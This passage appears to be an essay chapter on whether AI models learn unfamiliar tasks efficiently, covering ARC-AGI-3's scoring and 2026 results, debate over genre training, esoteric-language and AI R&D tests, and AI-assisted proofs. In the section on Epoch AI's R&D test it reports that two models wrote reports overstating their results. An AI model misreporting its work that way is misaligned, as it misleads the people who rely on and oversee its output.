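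ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as flowers, and rely only on core knowledge. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basics, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have learned.

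The designers also had a practical rule for deciding whether two games were different enough. If one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This partly solves the problem of dividing tasks into kinds. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but the designers could apply the rule before they saw any model's results.

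Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. Outside researchers can usually test only on the public set. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests an agent on all 25 public games and their 183 levels. The Foundation never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying moves that people made.

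### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took when they first met the same game. For each level that the model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the model's count. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a level score of 115%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the result.

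Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. Suppose a model completes three levels and then gets stuck:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 90 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
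| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 0% |
| Whole game | | | | | 12.2% |

The model has finished three-fifths of the levels but scores 12.2%, so a model can have a fair amount of success and still score low. In official runs, the Foundation saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. A model that would have needed 100 actions where a human needs 10 would therefore get nothing for that level instead of 1%.

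Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it (the third-fewest of five, for example), so people who got stuck do not affect it. The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two of the ten testers finished each one. Six or more testers finished many of the games, but one person playing all 135 would probably fail some.

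Only key presses count toward the score, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each one without penalty. This is a reasonable choice for testing the per-task argument, which concerns how much experience of a task a learner needs. However, a model that scores well can still be expensive to run.

### Nine months of scores

At launch, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists the best score as 0.37%, under a stricter baseline based on the second-best of the ten testers. The April version of the technical report, with the present baseline, puts the best model at 0.50%. In the following months, according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. Then the scores rose quickly:

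| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model can remember and do between steps. In the Foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older parts of a long session.

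OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in the summer, describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games after solving open problems in mathematics. The official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. With both settings on, OpenAI measured 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, rather than the tripling in the title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test. Harnesses that contain knowledge of the test are still not allowed.

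The adapter scores are the better comparison with people, because a human tester remembers what she tried three moves ago and why. Under the standard conditions, she would have to rely on a notepad for everything. The standard scores still matter for work that lasts longer than a model's memory, such as a six-month job, where the model would also depend on its notes.

The September result is the first to clearly match the human testers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for the 55 games, or about $340 a game. With the standard harness, more reasoning per move made runs cheaper because the model needed fewer moves.

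*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores and the year's contest results. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best entry, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.40 points behind, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Contest entries must run on a single graphics card without internet access. They are impressive engineering but poor evidence about generality, because their makers built them for these puzzles and games.

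### New games or a familiar genre?

The most direct reading of these scores is that the best models now learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people do. If so, the premise about networks is false for at least one large family of tasks that the test's designers kept secret and made different from one another.

The way the models play supports this reading. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two models failed in the spring. Opus 4.7 settled confidently on a wrong theory of a game. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas but committed to none of them. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. By September, Astra was writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. EMPA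 also learned games by working out their rules, but unlike Astra, it started with a language for the rules and a list of the objects.

Another possible explanation is that training had come to include games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Developers who know that the test consists of wordless puzzle games with hidden rules can generate thousands of similar games and reward a model for exploring them, finding the rules and recovering from mistakes. They would not need to see the private games. The model would then do well because it had practised that kind of task, which would largely fit the per-task argument.

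Most of the public evidence for this concerns Opus 5, which quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format was public, although nobody outside the company knows what it trained on. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games that no developer could have targeted. It scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having trained on the genre.

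Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, was not convinced, because a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty and one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few of the ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. He expects progress on games to resemble progress in programming, where models first mastered the popular tests and then became useful much more widely as researchers added harder and odder cases.

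Both explanations are probably partly true of Opus 5. Training on the genre wouldn't by itself explain why the model also improved on Witness, unless Witness belongs to the same genre, which is arguable. If general learning ability were the only cause, the improvements should have been closer in size, although the two tests use different scales and the squaring in ARC-AGI-3's scoring makes progress look abrupt. A model that goes from using five times as many actions as people to twice as many raises its score on a level from 4% to 25%. The Witness results also date from the summer and do not cover Astra, whose score with the adapter was more than three times as high.

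The models may also have become better at seeing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. The Foundation had rejected that explanation in the spring because of a test with a harness from Duke University. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without the harness and 97.1% with it, so it must have been able to perceive that game. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The Foundation took this as proof that hand-made strategies do not transfer, but the same scores would be expected if the model could perceive the first game and not the second. If perception was the main obstacle, part of the rise in scores since March has little to do with learning new tasks faster.

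Even if training did cover the genre, this would support the per-task argument less than it may seem to. By the Foundation's rule about shorter programs, each game is a different task, so a model that practised on other games would have transferred what it learned. The human testers had practised too, since most adults in San Francisco have played video games and all of them grew up moving objects around. A critic can still treat all wordless games with hidden rules as one kind of task. The premise about networks then holds, but the kind is so broad that people also prepare for it, and what remains in dispute is how much practice each side needed. Developers do not publish how many games their models trained on, so nobody outside the companies can compare the amounts.

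Several experiments could distinguish between the readings. Designers could make games after a model's training has ended and grade them by how much they differ from existing games, perhaps with the program-length rule. If the model is a general learner, the ratio of its actions to people's should stay about the same as the games become less familiar, but if it has learned a genre, the ratio should rise. A developer could also train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise on interactive puzzles, and publish both scores. Researchers could also put the same hidden rules into a different form, such as an unlabelled machine or a simulated chemistry set, and test whether the model can still work them out.

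The Foundation deliberately builds each new version of ARC around what current models still cannot do, so low scores at launch are close to guaranteed. Models that did very well on the older puzzles started near zero on ARC-AGI-3, which used a new format, but this is limited evidence that they learn one format at a time. The next version, planned for early 2027, will target the invention of new ideas.

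### Strange languages and real work

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Seungwook Han and colleagues tried to test models' reasoning separately from their knowledge. They gave the models simple algorithmic problems to solve in esoteric programming languages, which are deliberately awkward and have very little code written in them. A model that understands an algorithm, rather than just how it usually looks in Python, should be able to write it in any language whose rules it knows. The models did this poorly. Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was overfitted to their training data, because predicting text teaches facts and ways of reasoning together.

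They propose pretraining a network to reason by reinforcement learning from the start instead, on artificial tasks that become gradually harder, before it meets ordinary language. The network would process only a small amount of text at a time, to keep it from exploiting accidental connections between distant words, and look up facts in a separate memory. This resembles the step from AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, to AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself.

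But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most of what people reason about has neither. Turing's objection to teaching by reward alone also applies. Practice on brackets and digit patterns, a milder version of the idea, stopped helping once networks had read enough ordinary text. Training on rewards might work better, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading model.

In later tests with esoteric languages, the models in *EsoLang-Bench* still failed completely in three of the languages, while newer agents coped through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that generate other programs. This lets the agents reason in a language they trained on, so their success does not refute the claim that their reasoning depends on familiar material.

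In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported results on a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method from their training did better but did not fully solve the task.

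This is some of the best evidence for the premise about networks. The models know machine learning thoroughly, so they didn't fail for lack of knowledge. But the standard was demanding, because researchers publish the methods that work, and most people who try to improve on current training methods also fail. A fair comparison would include a group of human researchers with the same time and budget. The newer models' head start also shows that such a test soon stops being valid, because published methods become training material for the next generation of models.

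Ordinary office work is unfamiliar in a different way, because a particular workplace's documents and habits are mostly not on the internet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though a new employee might not meet it in the first week either.

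According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. It also outperformed most systems that developers had built specially to control robots. "No explicit training" is Anthropic's description, and it is unclear how much the model had read about robots or practised with other simulations. But if a general model can outperform systems trained for a task without being trained for it, the claim that general intelligence requires pretraining on each task needs at least some qualification.

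### Theorems that nobody had proved

An open problem has one great advantage as a test, which is that no solution can be in the training data. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex values of s. The hypothesis states that, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½. If true, this would limit how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from its expected value.

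Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude. The collaboration took about six weeks, Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster. Alpöge supplied the original strategy, and the model later found several surprising steps that the proof depends on. Independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, which checks proofs by computer, confirmed the result. In Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that probably no person fully understands the proof yet. That makes it hard to argue that the model was repeating something it had read.

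People had a smaller part in the next result. The invariant subspace problem is about linear operators, which generalise matrices to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, so the matrix maps the line through that vector into itself. An operator on a space with infinitely many dimensions may have none. For example, the operator that moves every entry of a sequence one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no eigenvector, but it does map the set of sequences that begin with zero into itself, and that set is a smaller space inside the whole. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the standard setting for such questions, has a closed subspace that it maps into itself, other than zero and the whole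 space.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

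These proofs rule out the crudest form of the premise, that a network can only reproduce solutions it has seen, but not the Foundation's version. Mathematics meets both of that version's conditions, since the models have read an enormous amount of it and a computer can check a formal proof exactly. A critic can therefore still count the Riemann hypothesis as one more instance of a heavily trained kind of task. But if one kind includes both a pupil's first geometry proof and a problem mathematicians couldn't solve for over 160 years, being restricted to the kinds one has trained on is not much of a limitation. Alpöge also trained for many years before he could contribute a strategy, and nobody expects a person to prove such theorems without preparation.

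The proofs also don't show that models learn efficiently. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of liquids and gases. Port reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least ten million dollars. Globes adds that some critics think OpenAI relied more on earlier researchers' work than it acknowledged. Effort on this scale can make up for slow learning when every attempt can be checked. But an open problem has no worked examples of its solution, so the models had to produce whatever they needed beyond their training and the existing literature.

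Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, a week before the Riemann hypothesis announcement, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

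One can accept this forecast and still think Patel was right in June about how much data models need. If a network can master any field where developers can supply enough practice and a reliable check, it might master one field after another even if it needs a great deal of training for each. AI research is particularly important because a system that mastered it could look for ways to learn from less data. It is also partly checkable, since an experiment shows whether a new training method lowers the loss. But an experiment costs much more than checking a proof, and its result may not hold for larger models. Epoch's test was a small sample of this kind of work, and the better of the two models that did not know the answer got 15% of the way.
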